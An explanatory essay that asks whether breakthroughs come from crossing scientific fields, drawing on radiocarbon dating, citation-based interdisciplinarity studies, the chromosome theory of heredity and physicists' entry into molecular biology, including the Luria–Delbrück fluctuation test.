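# Cross-disciplinary breakthroughs and whether scientific fields are porous to top performers

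## The claim that scientific fields are porous, and its terms

Most scientists train, publish and find jobs within one field, such as organic chemistry or prehistoric archaeology. But many celebrated discoveries connected fields that had been separate, and some people infer that the boundaries between fields do not stop the best researchers. Historians and philosophers have examined this idea through individual discoveries, and more recently researchers have studied it statistically, using the reference lists of millions of papers.

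Radiocarbon dating is a good example of such a discovery. A living thing takes in carbon, a tiny share of which is the radioactive isotope carbon-14. When it dies, the intake stops but the carbon-14 keeps decaying at a fixed rate, so the amount left in a piece of wood gives its age. Willard Libby, a chemist at the University of Chicago, developed the measurement in the 1940s. To test it, Arnold and Libby (1949, *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content*) burned about an ounce of wood at a time, turned the gas back into solid carbon and counted the radioactive decays from 8 grams of it. This took a chemist's skill, but it also took wood of roughly known age, which archaeologists, museums and tree-ring specialists supplied. One piece was a deck board from the funerary boat of the Egyptian king Sesostris III. Historical evidence put its age at about 3,792 years, and the radiocarbon measurement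 gave 3,700, plus or minus 400.

Before radiocarbon dating, archaeologists dated prehistoric sites by the changing style of artefacts and by occasional imports from civilisations with calendars. According to World Archaeology's *Radiocarbon Revolution*, many assumed that the great stone monuments of Western Europe imitated Egyptian and Near Eastern ones. According to Renfrew (1970), in *The Tree-Ring Calibration of Radiocarbon*, the first radiocarbon dates for Neolithic Europe were a millennium earlier than those in existing chronologies, and correcting them against tree rings pushed them back several more centuries. Many of the monuments turned out to be older than the pyramids, and the imitation theory collapsed. Renfrew (2009), in *Archaeology Introduction*, called this the most decisive development in twentieth-century archaeology. Delley, in *The Long Revolution of Radiocarbon*, objects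 that this is a partisan's history. Swiss prehistorians of the 1950s liked the prestige of nuclear physics well before they trusted radiocarbon dates, which were expensive and often inconsistent.

### The argument in four steps

Stories like this one invite a general conclusion, and lately people have extended it from scientists to machines. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The best research often joins distant fields.
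2. It does so because of how useful knowledge is distributed (the missing piece of a problem often lies in another field), and not only because joining fields is in fashion.
3. So a researcher selected for success will tend to cross field lines.
4. So an AI system selected for research success will tend to cross them too.

Fashion is a serious rival explanation in step 2. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* points out that governments and international organisations have pushed researchers towards interdisciplinary work, often taking its value for granted. Training has shifted as well. In *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018) cite a US survey in which 40% of new doctorates in 2013 reported two or more dissertation fields, up from 24% in 2001. If crossing fields succeeds mainly because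 funders reward it, the pattern could fade when their priorities change, and it would be weak evidence of where the solutions to problems lie.

Step 3 is easy to accept too quickly, because crossing fields can improve a paper's odds of success even if most top work stays within one field. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 papers cross a field line, and that 25 of those 100 become highly cited, compared with 75 of the other 900. A crossing paper would then be three times as likely to become highly cited, yet three quarters of the highly cited papers would have stayed within one field. The argument also moves from papers to people, though a scientist might cross into another field once, do the best work of their career there, and then return to their original field.

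Step 4 holds only if whatever makes crossing pay for people also makes it pay for a system with different training and different costs.

The literature is divided between two positions. The first, the crossing view, holds that breakthroughs come disproportionately from people who bring in something from outside the field. In this view, specialists grow attached to their theories, stop noticing what does not fit, and do not read the fields that contain material that would help them. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* argues this for many kinds of outsiders, including people who change fields in mid-career.

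On the depth view, a newcomer cannot tell which problems matter or which attempts have already failed. Learning this takes years, and it takes longer as the burden of knowledge (the amount a person must learn to reach a field's frontier) grows. On this view, breakthroughs come mostly from specialists, and when ideas from another field do help, only a specialist can see how to use them.

### What counts as a field

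Darden (1978), in *Discoveries and The Emergence of New Fields in Science*, characterises a field by its parts:

- a central problem;
- a domain of items that researchers take to be facts about that problem;
- general explanatory factors and goals, which set expectations about how to solve it;
- techniques and methods;
- concepts, laws and theories that try to meet the explanatory goals.

The archaeology of prehistoric Europe around 1950 fits this well enough. Its problem was how cultures changed before writing, its facts were finds and their order in time, and many archaeologists expected innovations to have spread outward from the Near East. Radiocarbon dating entered the field as a technique, then changed the facts by revising the order of the finds, which overturned that expectation.

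Researchers in a field also share a vocabulary and places to publish. Statisticians can see where papers are published, but nobody can extract a central problem from ten million papers, so large studies treat a group of journals or a set of subject codes as a field. The number of fields then depends on the classification scheme. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, count about 250 categories in Web of Science, a large citation database, and about 4,000 in the scheme behind the Leiden Ranking of universities. They argue that no single level of detail is best, since citation analysis, information science and the social sciences could each count as a field.

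Fields look more porous under a finer classification, because there are more boundaries to cross. Abramo and colleagues decided against one scheme of more than 2,000 clusters partly because it would have made practically every paper look highly interdisciplinary. A claim that some percentage of papers cross fields therefore means little unless the reader knows how large the fields are.

Crossing means using knowledge, methods or people from another field, or contributing them to one. A field is porous if its best work often depends on material from outside it. A porous field can still have firm boundaries. Archaeologists, for example, kept their own departments and journals while relying on other scientists' radiation counters to date their finds. Porosity is a matter of degree and may vary between fields, so the general claim could be true of archaeology but not of number theory. A top performer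 is a researcher, team or system at the extreme upper end of research success, as measured by prizes, citations or problems solved. Different measures may identify different top performers.

### Citations, co-citations and hit papers

Most of the statistical evidence rests on citations. A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to an earlier work, and the number of citations a paper receives roughly indicates how much other researchers used it. Raw counts are misleading when comparing fields because citation habits differ. Biologists, for instance, cite far more than information scientists do. A field-normalised count corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 20 citations scores 2 if that average is 10, while a paper with 30 citations scores only 0.5 if the average is 60.

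Correcting for citation differences between fields can change the conclusion about whether crossing them is associated with higher impact. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reviews an earlier study of Dutch physics programmes, in which the more interdisciplinary programmes received fewer raw citations than those at the core of physics. The gap shrank when the analysts used relative measures. But a paper that sits between two fields is hard to normalise because it has no obvious average to be compared with. Waltman and van Eck add that the choice of how finely to divide fields is normative. An analyst who keeps correcting for differences between ever smaller subfields will eventually remove every difference.

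A hit paper is one in the top few per cent by citations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes thresholds at the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent of a field. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019) uses the top 10 per cent of all papers from the same year, and its published version, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), keeps the 10 per cent threshold. That is a generous threshold for a breakthrough. Citations also reflect social and institutional trends, and they can miss originality or practical use. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* acknowledges this limit in its own forecasts of scientific impact.

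Two journals are co-cited when one paper's references include both. The more often two journals are co-cited, the closer they are considered to be. Arnold and Libby's short reference list contains both the *Physical Review* and the *Tree-Ring Bulletin*, which must have been an uncommon pairing in 1949. An atypical combination is a pair of journals that are co-cited less often than chance would predict. A paper's conventionality is the extent to which its references make the usual pairings.

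### Four things that cross

Radiocarbon dating spread from chemistry to archaeology without Libby or the archaeologists changing fields. Libby won the 1960 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, although the official wording on Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1960* lists archaeology first among the method's uses. The case is therefore strong evidence that archaeology could absorb a technique from another field, but almost no evidence that brilliant chemists move into archaeology.

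Theories can also cross between fields, but this requires the fields to agree about how the world works, which borrowing an instrument does not. Archaeologists could use carbon dates without holding any view about nuclear decay, provided the dates were right. Darden and Maull's *Interfield Theories* defines an interfield theory as one that bridges two fields by explaining how they are related. The chromosome theory of heredity, for example, tied the patterns that geneticists found in breeding experiments to structures that cell biologists saw under the microscope.

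People cross between fields when they change the one they work in. Venki Ramakrishnan, for example, moved from physics to biology and later won a Nobel Prize for work on the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. A biography alone seldom shows whether a scientist who succeeded after such a move brought along a method or a way of posing problems, or was simply very able and willing to start again.

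The last thing is a team's mix of backgrounds, which is only loosely tied to the knowledge a paper uses. Italian university professors must each belong to exactly one of 370 official fields, so Abramo and colleagues could compare the authors' fields with the references in 43,667 publications. The two measures agree on average. Papers by a single author cited work from an average of 5.6 subject categories, papers by several authors from one field 6.5, and papers by authors from different fields 7.9. But individual papers can depart widely from this pattern. The three papers with the most diverse references each had a single author, and one of them, a physicist's study of geometric tessellations, cited 31 categories. About 5% of the mixed-field papers cited only one category.

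A count of authors' fields would probably misclassify Arnold and Libby's own paper as the work of one field, since both men worked at Chicago's Institute for Nuclear Studies. Yet Kern (2020), in *Archaeology enters the ‘atomic age’*, describes radiocarbon dating as a collaboration that its archaeologist users and private funders deeply shaped. A joint committee of anthropologists and geologists advised on the test samples, and its members appear in the paper's text but not in its author list.

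Shi and Evans found that the kinds of crossing also differ in how strongly they are associated with success. They scored the variety of places where a scientist had published, the variety across a team, and the distance between a team's background and the audience of the journal it published in, which they call an expedition. Among biomedical papers, the chance of a hit rose gradually with the first two and much faster with the third. An expedition doesn't require a varied career or a mixed team, since a group of like-minded physicists publishing for biologists would qualify. A finding about expeditions is therefore not evidence for hiring a mixed team, nor does a count of mixed teams show that top scientists work across fields. Step 3 of the argument is about what researchers do, while much of the evidence for step 1 is about what papers cite.

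### New work and interdisciplinary work

Interdisciplinary research, which combines methods, data or theories from two or more fields, is easily confused with novel research, which adds something new. *New and atypical combinations*, by Fontana, Iori and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two Nobel prizes in physics, both for new work but only one for work that needed several fields. The 2007 prize rewarded the discovery of giant magnetoresistance, a large change in the electrical resistance of thin magnetic layers when a magnetic field acts on them. By the paper's account, this discovery came out of atomic physics. The 2005 prize rewarded, in part, laser-based precision spectroscopy, which measures the frequencies of light with extreme accuracy. The paper describes this work as a combination of materials science, spectroscopy, chemistry, optoelectronics and atomic physics.

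The example is a little less clear-cut than it looks, because most physicists would classify giant magnetoresistance as solid-state physics, which overlaps with materials science, a mix of physics, chemistry and engineering. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* uses this overlap to make the converse point that the combination is interdisciplinary but, after decades of use, no longer novel. Similarly, an archaeologist who sends charcoal to a radiocarbon dating laboratory today crosses fields without doing anything new.

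Reference lists are poor at distinguishing novelty from interdisciplinarity. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) scores novelty by rare journal pairings and interdisciplinarity by the diversity of the fields cited, but both scores come from the same references. Fontana and colleagues tested the rare-pairing measure on 230,854 physics articles and found that it largely overlapped with standard measures of interdisciplinarity. They attribute this to reference lists recording the ingredients of a piece of work but not how they were combined. A physicist who arranges familiar physics in a new way may cite no unusual pairing of journals, and the measure failed to flag as novel a number of articles behind Nobel-winning discoveries. Studies that look for breakthroughs among rare pairings will tend to miss those made inside a single field, which are the most relevant to the depth view.

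## How a theory comes to join two fields

Philosophers of science have used a few well-documented discoveries, most of them in biology, to study how researchers fit ideas from different fields together. Much of this work goes back to Darden and Maull, who in 1977 described which links an interfield theory can make, when scientists are likely to propose one, and what happens to the two fields afterwards.

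### Interfield theories and reductions

At the time, philosophers mostly treated links between sciences as reductions. In Ernest Nagel's account, one branch of science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's theory, roughly as the laws of gas pressure follow from the mechanics of molecules. Enough reductions would unify science by making each theory a special case of a more general one. If fields usually joined this way, the boundary between two fields would no longer serve a purpose once researchers had successfully crossed it.

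Darden and Maull reply that Nagel confused fields with theories. A field includes techniques and goals as well as theories, and nobody can deduce a technique from another field's theory. A field may also contain several competing theories, or none, while fields themselves seldom compete. Their definition of a field, which is close to the one Darden published a year later, deliberately leaves out institutions. They also don't expect science to divide neatly into fields. A historian of the nineteenth century might ask when biology became a field, whereas a historian of the twentieth would look at the fields within biology.

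An interfield theory asserts a relation between the things that two fields study. Darden and Maull list four kinds of relation, which can overlap:

- Researchers in one field find the physical location of something that researchers in the other have postulated. With more knowledge, this may become a relation of part to whole.
- Researchers in one field find out what a thing postulated in the other physically consists of.
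- One field deals with a thing's structure and the other with its function.
- The things that one field deals with cause the effects that the other investigates.

On their account, such a theory is likely to appear when scientists already know of some connection between the fields, researchers in both are trying to explain different aspects of the same phenomenon, and a question comes up in one field that its own methods cannot answer. These conditions all concern the state of the two fields. Exceptional talent plays no part in the account, though it may well affect who proposes the theory first.

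### The chromosome theory of heredity

Around 1900, two groups of biologists studied heredity in different ways. One group, the cytologists, looked at cells under the microscope. Many thought the hereditary material was in the chromosomes, dark-staining bodies in the cell's nucleus, but they could not tell how a chromosome gave an animal a particular trait. The German biologist Theodor Boveri had studied embryos that lacked whole chromosomes, but the loss changed many traits at once.

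Geneticists bred plants and animals and counted the offspring. Their field took shape between 1900 and 1905, after Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently arrived at the law that Gregor Mendel had found in peas decades earlier. The counts made sense if each individual carried two factors for a trait (now called genes), one from each parent, and put only one of them into each egg or sperm cell. But geneticists had never seen these factors, and breeding experiments could not show where in the cell they were. Cytologists could see chromosomes but had to guess their function.

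In *On the Morphology of the Chromosome Group in Brachystola magna* (1902), the American cytologist Walter Sutton concluded from his work on grasshoppers that chromosomes keep their individuality, that they come in pairs with one member from each parent, and that the pairs separate when germ cells (eggs and sperm) form. He ended the paper by hinting that this could matter for heredity. Breeders had inferred much the same about Mendel's factors, and in 1903 and 1904 Sutton and Boveri independently proposed that the factors lie in or on the chromosomes.

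Forsdyke (2000) points out in *Hybridism and the Germ-Cell* that the American zoologist Michael Guyer also seems to have reached a similar idea, by studying hybrid pigeons. In 1900 Guyer suggested that a hybrid's offspring sometimes revert to one of the original species because some germ cells carry chromosome material from that species alone. The fact that several people found the link within a few years fits the view that the state of the fields made it likely. August Weismann had placed hereditary units in the chromosomes in 1892, but there was no field of genetics yet to supply breeding results for comparison.

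The table below shows how findings in the two fields matched. It draws on Darden and Maull and on *Localization of the Hereditary Material in the Germ Cells* (1915), the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan's summary of the evidence.

| Breeding results | Chromosomes under the microscope | How the match came about |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors for each trait, one from each parent | Two of each kind of chromosome, one from each parent | Researchers knew both before the theory |
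| The two factors separate when germ cells form | The two chromosomes separate when germ cells form | Researchers knew both before the theory |
| Factors for different traits pass on independently | Maternal and paternal chromosomes mix at random | Sutton predicted the chromosome behaviour |
| Some traits tend to stay together | There are few chromosomes, so each must carry many factors | Sutton and Boveri predicted the breeding result |
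| Traits that usually stay together sometimes come apart | Paired chromosomes twist around each other | Cytologists had seen the twisting but thought it unimportant |

Breeding results corrected a mistake about how chromosomes separate. According to Sutton, cytologists had assumed that the chromosomes from an animal's mother stayed together as a set, as did those from its father, and that the two sets separated whole when the animal made germ cells. If so, the animal could make only two kinds of germ cell, and it would pass on its mother's traits all together or not at all. But breeders had found that many traits are inherited independently. Each pair of chromosomes must therefore separate at random, independently of the other pairs, so an animal with four pairs can make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of germ cell. Later microscope work confirmed the random separation.

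Cytology corrected genetics as well. An animal has far more hereditary factors than chromosomes, so many factors must share a chromosome. Factors on the same chromosome should be inherited together, contrary to Mendel's rule that factors are inherited independently. Boveri and Sutton predicted such exceptions, and geneticists found them. By 1915 Morgan could report that more than 100 mutant traits of the fruit fly *Drosophila* fell into four groups, the same number as the fly's pairs of chromosomes. One group had only two traits, and one chromosome pair is likewise very small.

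Traits in the same group were sometimes inherited separately. White eyes and yellow wings usually passed on together, but about one time in a hundred they did not. Morgan suggested that paired chromosomes swap pieces when they twist around each other. Cytologists had seen these crossings but knew of no function for them. Once the crossings seemed to explain a breeding result, researchers began to study them closely.

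Calvin Bridges, who worked with Morgan and used both breeding and the microscope, supplied perhaps the most impressive test. A factor on the X chromosome affects a fly's eye colour. Females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so a white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father should have white-eyed sons and red-eyed daughters. In one strain, about 5% of the offspring were instead red-eyed sons and white-eyed daughters. Bridges suspected that their mothers carried an extra sex chromosome, worked out from breeding evidence that it had to be a Y, and confirmed this under the microscope. As Morgan explains, the extra Y sometimes pairs with one X, leaving the other X free to end up in the same egg as the first. A daughter can then get both her X chromosomes, and therefore her white eyes, from her mother.

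Agreement came slowly. Morgan, who had started out as an embryologist, at first refused to accept Sutton and Boveri's theory. Even in 1915, he conceded that the explanation of how chromosomes exchange pieces was less secure than the rest. According to the PhilArchive abstract of Raphael Falk's *Linkage* (2003), direct evidence matching breeding results to visible changes in chromosomes stayed scarce until researchers used X-rays to cause major rearrangements.

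### Genes, enzymes and the shapes of proteins

Darden and Maull's other two cases are about causes. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes for digesting lactose, a milk sugar, only when related sugars are available. Some mutants make them all the time, and geneticists traced the mutation to a place on the chromosome separate from the enzyme genes. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this with the operon theory. A gene there produces a repressor, which attaches to the DNA where the cell would start reading the enzyme genes and stops the cell from reading them. When the sugar is present, it binds to the repressor and keeps it off the DNA.

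By then the founders of molecular biology, several of whom had trained as physicists, had worked out that genes were stretches of DNA, so geneticists and biochemists had good reason to expect further links. Genetic experiments could not show what the repressor was made of, but biochemists isolated it in 1966 and confirmed that it was a protein. They identified it by its binding to the sugar, a property that followed from the theory, which was based on genetic findings.

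During the years of failed attempts to isolate the repressor, Monod and colleagues noticed that its activity followed an S-shaped curve like that of certain enzymes and of haemoglobin. They wondered whether these proteins shared a structural feature. This was a question for physical chemists, so work that had linked genetics to biochemistry now led to a link between biochemistry and physical chemistry. In 1965 Monod, Wyman and Changeux proposed the theory of allosteric regulation, in which a small molecule binds to one site on a protein and changes the protein's shape, which alters how well another site works.

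### Vitamins and coenzymes

In all these cases, researchers already had good reason to think that both fields were dealing with the same thing. The discovery that some B vitamins are ingredients of coenzymes, small molecules that certain enzymes need to work, was different. Bechtel (1984), in *Reconceptualizations and Interfield Connections*, treats it as an interfield theory but argues that scientists in each field first had to change their idea of what they were studying.

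In research on diet, birds that ate only polished rice developed an illness like beriberi, a human disease of the nerves. Small amounts of rice polishings, the part of the grain that milling removes, cured them. The polishings might have worked by destroying whatever caused the disease, so the cure did not yet show that food contains vitamins. Funk (1912) described such illnesses as deficiency diseases, which occur when people live for long periods on an unvarying diet that lacks a substance their metabolism needs. According to Bechtel, the idea of vitamins as dietary substances itself came from uniting two previously distinct fields.

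On the chemical side, Arthur Harden and William Young showed in 1906 that the enzyme in yeast juice could not ferment sugar without a heat-resistant coenzyme. Bechtel (1986) writes in *Building Interlevel Theories* that the coenzyme's function became apparent once Otto Warburg had discovered the chemistry of the reaction in the 1930s. Coenzymes carry chemical groups between reactions. This idea too came from uniting two approaches to the chemistry of respiration.

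After that, a vitamin could be understood as part of a coenzyme. Students now learn from Rose-Hulman's *Vitamins and Nutrition* that the body uses niacin (nicotinic acid) to make the coenzyme NAD, and that a niacin shortage causes pellagra. Thiamin goes into a different coenzyme, and a thiamin shortage causes beriberi. By 1939, Kohn and Bernheim's *The Blood V-Factor (Coenzyme) Level in Normal and Pathological Subjects* described the importance of coenzymes containing nicotinic acid as generally accepted.

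Nearly thirty years passed between Harden and Young's discovery of the coenzyme and Warburg's work on its chemistry. A chemist who had read everything about vitamins in 1912 would probably have found little to use, because nobody had yet described either substance in a way that showed the connection. This is a problem for the idea that the answer to a question in one field often lies in another. Sometimes the other field has found the right substance but hasn't yet described it well enough for a researcher from outside to use.

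The related discovery of how cells use phosphate to transfer energy supports the crossing view better. Bechtel explains that chemists had found many of the reactions before 1930 without seeing what they were for. Harden and Young had found a sugar compound containing phosphate, but they left it out of the main pathway of fermentation because it fermented too slowly. Specialists assumed that any intermediate substance must ferment as fast as sugar. This assumption failed here because preparing the yeast extract had destroyed crucial enzymes.

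Gustav Embden started from the physiological observation that working muscle gives off phosphoric acid. In the early 1930s he proposed a pathway with many phosphate compounds, relying on evidence that others had already found but interpreted in more traditional ways. Most of the phosphate later turned out to come from elsewhere in the muscle, but the observation had still led him in the right direction. Bechtel credits this kind of progress to people who considered both the chemistry and its physiological purpose. Embden was not a newcomer, though, and had published on the chemistry of muscle since at least 1912.

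### How far the boundaries held

If two fields can join without merging, unity comes in degrees. Grantham (2004), in *Conceptualizing the (Dis)unity of Science*, proposes that fields become more unified as the connections between them grow in number or significance, even when one cannot be reduced to the other. Theoretical connections relate the fields' objects, concepts and generalisations. Practical connections include using one field's rules of thumb to generate hypotheses in the other, and finding ways to combine their different kinds of data. Grantham's example is the classification of organisms, which some biologists base on fossils and others on living species. Radiocarbon dating would count as a strong practical connection but a weak theoretical one, because archaeologists learned to combine carbon dates with their own evidence while nuclear chemistry changed little.

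Citation counts would miss much of the chromosome theory's significance, because it was a single connection between two fields that mattered more than many passing citations.

Darden and Maull conclude that fields remain separate even after a theory links them. Geneticists kept breeding flies, and cytologists kept studying cells, including many parts that had little to do with Mendelian inheritance. On this view, science is a network of separate fields connected at particular points. Darden (2006) argues similarly in *Relations Among Fields* that Mendelian genetics and molecular biology uncovered separate mechanisms that operate at different times in heredity. An ambitious geneticist in 1905 therefore had a much better reason to learn about chromosomes than about most other subjects.

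Someone who thinks fields are porous can reply that one theory connecting two fields may be enough to make them so. The chromosome theory overturned an assumption in cytology, showed that one of Mendel's laws had limits, and raised new questions in both fields. Genetics was porous by 1915, since some of its best work depended on what cytologists knew.

Whether the old fields survived also depends on how one counts fields. In a footnote, Darden and Maull admit that cytogenetics, the study of heredity through chromosomes, could count as a third field with Bridges among its members, but they find this needlessly complicated. The geneticist L. C. Dunn did count it as a field and, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (2013), dated its beginning to Sutton's 1903 paper. If Dunn was right, later researchers who combined breeding with microscopy were specialists in a field that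 an earlier combination of two fields had created. Darden (2006), in *Relations Among Fields in the Evolutionary Synthesis*, adds that which fields exist is contingent, since evolutionary studies would contain different ones today if an earlier theory of the origin of species had been correct.

Both sides have a point, and the cases best fit a modest version of porosity, in which fields open to each other at particular places after enough preparation, and an opening can then matter a great deal. Darden and Maull's analysis does not show how common such openings are. They chose successful theories from modern biology and leave open how far their analysis extends. They do not look for pairs of fields that met all their conditions and produced nothing, or for scientists who spent years on a link that did not exist, so their conditions describe successful crossings better than they predict new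 ones.

How much researchers had to learn from another field also varied, even within one discovery. Sutton and Boveri needed little more from genetics than Mendel's law to propose the chromosome theory, and a cytologist could learn that law in an afternoon. Testing the theory as Bridges did required skill in both breeding flies and reading their chromosomes.

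## What physicists brought to biology

The people who built the chromosome theory were all biologists. Their theory located the genes but did not explain what a gene consists of or how a cell copies it. From the 1930s, some physicists took up those questions, and several won Nobel Prizes for work in the new field of molecular biology. They are a standard example of outsiders transforming a science, although what they brought from physics varied considerably among them.

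### From atoms to bacterial viruses

Max Delbrück trained in Germany as a theoretical physicist and wrote his doctoral thesis on the bond between two lithium atoms. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces his interest in biology to Niels Bohr, with whom he worked in Copenhagen in 1931. Bohr held that light behaves as waves in some experiments and as particles in others, and that no experiment can show both at once. He wondered whether life was similar, and whether measuring the position of every molecule in an animal might make it impossible to observe it behaving as an animal. Delbrück found the idea intriguing but was annoyed that Bohr didn't know enough biology to develop it, so he decided to learn some himself.

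Max Delbrück took a job as a physicist in Berlin, partly because a biology institute was nearby, and organised private discussions with biologists. In 1935 he published a paper on mutation with the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky and Karl Zimmer, who studied the biological effects of radiation. Delbrück mainly contributed a model of the gene as an unusually stable molecule that changes only when something like radiation gives it a large amount of energy. In *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology*, Delbrück (1969) recalled that in the 1930s it was far from obvious that genes were molecules. He also conceded that the group had hoped to find the gene's chemistry through radiation experiments and never did.

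In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit-fly genetics from Morgan's group, but he found its specialised language too hard to master in a reasonable time. Then he came across Emory Ellis, who was working there on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. About half an hour after a phage infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. On a dish covered with bacteria, each phage leaves a clear spot that a researcher can count without a microscope. Delbrück had dreamed of doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and he asked to join Ellis.

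Delbrück brought a preference for the simplest possible system and the mathematics to analyse it. The techniques were Ellis's, and the geneticist H. J. Muller had suggested in 1922 that phages could be used to study genes. Delbrück had to learn little more than how to grow bacteria and phages. After trying to enter a mature field and giving up, he succeeded in a very small one. His later collaborator Salvador Luria thought that around 1940 the two of them were probably the only people studying phages with these questions in mind.

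### The fluctuation test

Luria was an Italian doctor who, according to Genes to Genomes, was bored with medicine. He read the 1935 paper in Rome while specialising in radiology and dabbling in physics. By the time he met Delbrück, he was a refugee in New York, working on phages.

When a researcher adds phages to a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the bacteria die. A few survive, and their descendants are resistant to that phage. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) compared two explanations. Under the acquired immunity hypothesis, every bacterium has a tiny chance of surviving an attack, and survivors pass on their immunity. Under the mutation hypothesis, a few bacteria became resistant by chance while the culture was still growing, and the phages merely killed the others. Direct observation couldn't settle the question, because the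 only way to find out whether a bacterium was resistant was to expose it to phages.

Luria's counts of resistant bacteria varied wildly from one culture to another, which at first looked like a fault in the experiment. In his autobiography, quoted in Robert Robbins's introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper, he says the answer came to him at a faculty dance in 1943, when a colleague who had been losing dimes in a slot machine suddenly hit the jackpot. Luria realised that resistant bacteria might also come in jackpots, and that the variation could show which hypothesis was right.

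Under acquired immunity, a culture of 100 million bacteria, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving, would have 10 survivors on average. Because each survival is rare and independent of the others, the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The variance would therefore also be 10, and most cultures would have between 4 and 16 survivors.

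If resistance comes from mutation, the number of resistant cells depends heavily on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates in the last generation adds one resistant cell, but one that mutates nine generations earlier leaves 512. Early mutations are rarer because there are fewer bacteria to mutate. The table gives a simplified version of the paper's calculation for a culture that averages one mutation in its last generation.

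| Generations before the end | Average number of mutations | Resistant cells from each | Added to the mean | Added to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Total for generations 0 to 9 | about 2 | | 10 | 1,023 |

Going back one generation halves the number of mutations and doubles the size of each family, so each generation adds the same amount to the mean. But each generation's contribution to the variance is the number of mutations times the square of the family size. Two generations back, that is 1/4 × 4² = 4. The average culture has 10 resistant bacteria, as before, but the variance is about a hundred times higher. Very early mutations are too rare to turn up in a few dozen cultures, so the paper also gives a lower expected variance for a limited number of cultures.

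Luria first checked that his counting method wasn't causing the variation. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, about equal, as they should be for random samples. He then grew 20 separate cultures, each started from at most a few hundred bacteria, and tested a sample from each. The mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694, about 61 times the mean. Eleven of the samples contained no resistant bacteria, and one contained 107. The other series of separate cultures also varied far more than would be expected if immunity were acquired.

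The same reasoning gave an estimate of the mutation rate. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. If the average number of mutations per culture is *m*, the Poisson distribution implies that a fraction e^−*m* of cultures will have none. Setting this equal to 29/87 gives *m* = 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 220 million bacteria. A second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a rate about five times higher for the same experiment. Luria and Delbrück attributed the difference to more early mutations than their theory expected.

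A footnote to the paper credits Delbrück with the theory and Luria with the experiments. This slightly understates Luria's contribution, since he also thought of comparing separate cultures. Hayes reports that Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory two weeks after hearing of the idea. The physicist therefore supplied the mathematics for a doctor's insight, though the doctor had spent time around physicists. Microbiologists had also come close to the answer. In 1929 Macfarlane Burnet found colonies that looked unusual before he added any phages and later proved resistant, which pointed towards mutation but didn't settle the question.

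### The physicists who followed

Delbrück and Luria began working with the microbiologist Alfred Hershey, and a loose network known as the phage group formed around them. Delbrück persuaded its members to concentrate on the same seven phages and one strain of bacteria so that they could compare results. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. Applicants for the first course had to pass a mathematics test.

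Many people learned of Delbrück's gene model from *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. He described the gene as a molecule carrying a kind of code, and suggested that the study of life might reveal unknown laws of physics. According to François Jacob, quoted by Greslehner (2023) in *Molecular Biology*, this appealed to young physicists after the war because many were shocked by the atomic bomb and some disliked the slow pace and huge machines of nuclear physics. Francis Crick said that the book's main point was one "only a physicist would feel it necessary to make", but that it was exciting and very timely. According to *Deep Reads*, the biochemist Max Perutz thought that the true parts of the book were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be false.

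The book's influence is hard to measure because the evidence is mostly people's later recollections. Lists of those who acknowledged a debt to it include Delbrück, who had moved into biology years before it was published, and James Watson, who had trained as a biologist.

Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, took the phage course in 1947. He brought to biology mainly a talent for devising apparatus. With the chemist Aaron Novick he built the chemostat, in which fresh nutrients flow in and old culture flows out at a steady rate, so that the bacteria never stop growing. Jacques Monod developed the same idea independently in Paris. Another prediction of the mutation hypothesis was that the proportion of resistant bacteria should rise steadily in a growing culture. Luria had tried to test this and found his measurements too erratic, but the prediction held up when tested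 with the chemostat.

Maurice Wilkins had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the atomic bomb. At King's College London he studied DNA fibres using X-ray diffraction, a technique from physics that reveals how atoms are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays. He had to learn how to prepare and handle the fibres, and he relied on unusually good DNA from the Swiss chemist Rudolf Signer. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist at the same laboratory, got the clearest pictures.

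Crick had a physics degree and had worked on naval mines. Works in Progress credits him with bringing in concepts from physics and treating heredity as a problem of structural information, rather than mastering biochemical techniques. This is partly right, since he helped work out mathematically how a helix scatters X-rays. But he also spent years learning about crystals and proteins, and the double helix depended on chemists. Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains matching amounts of certain bases, its chemical letters, and Jerry Donohue told Watson that the textbooks showed the bases in the wrong form. Physics alone would have supplied only part of what seemed new about molecular biology in the 1950s, which, according to Olby (1990) in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, was the link between studies of structure and studies of heredity.

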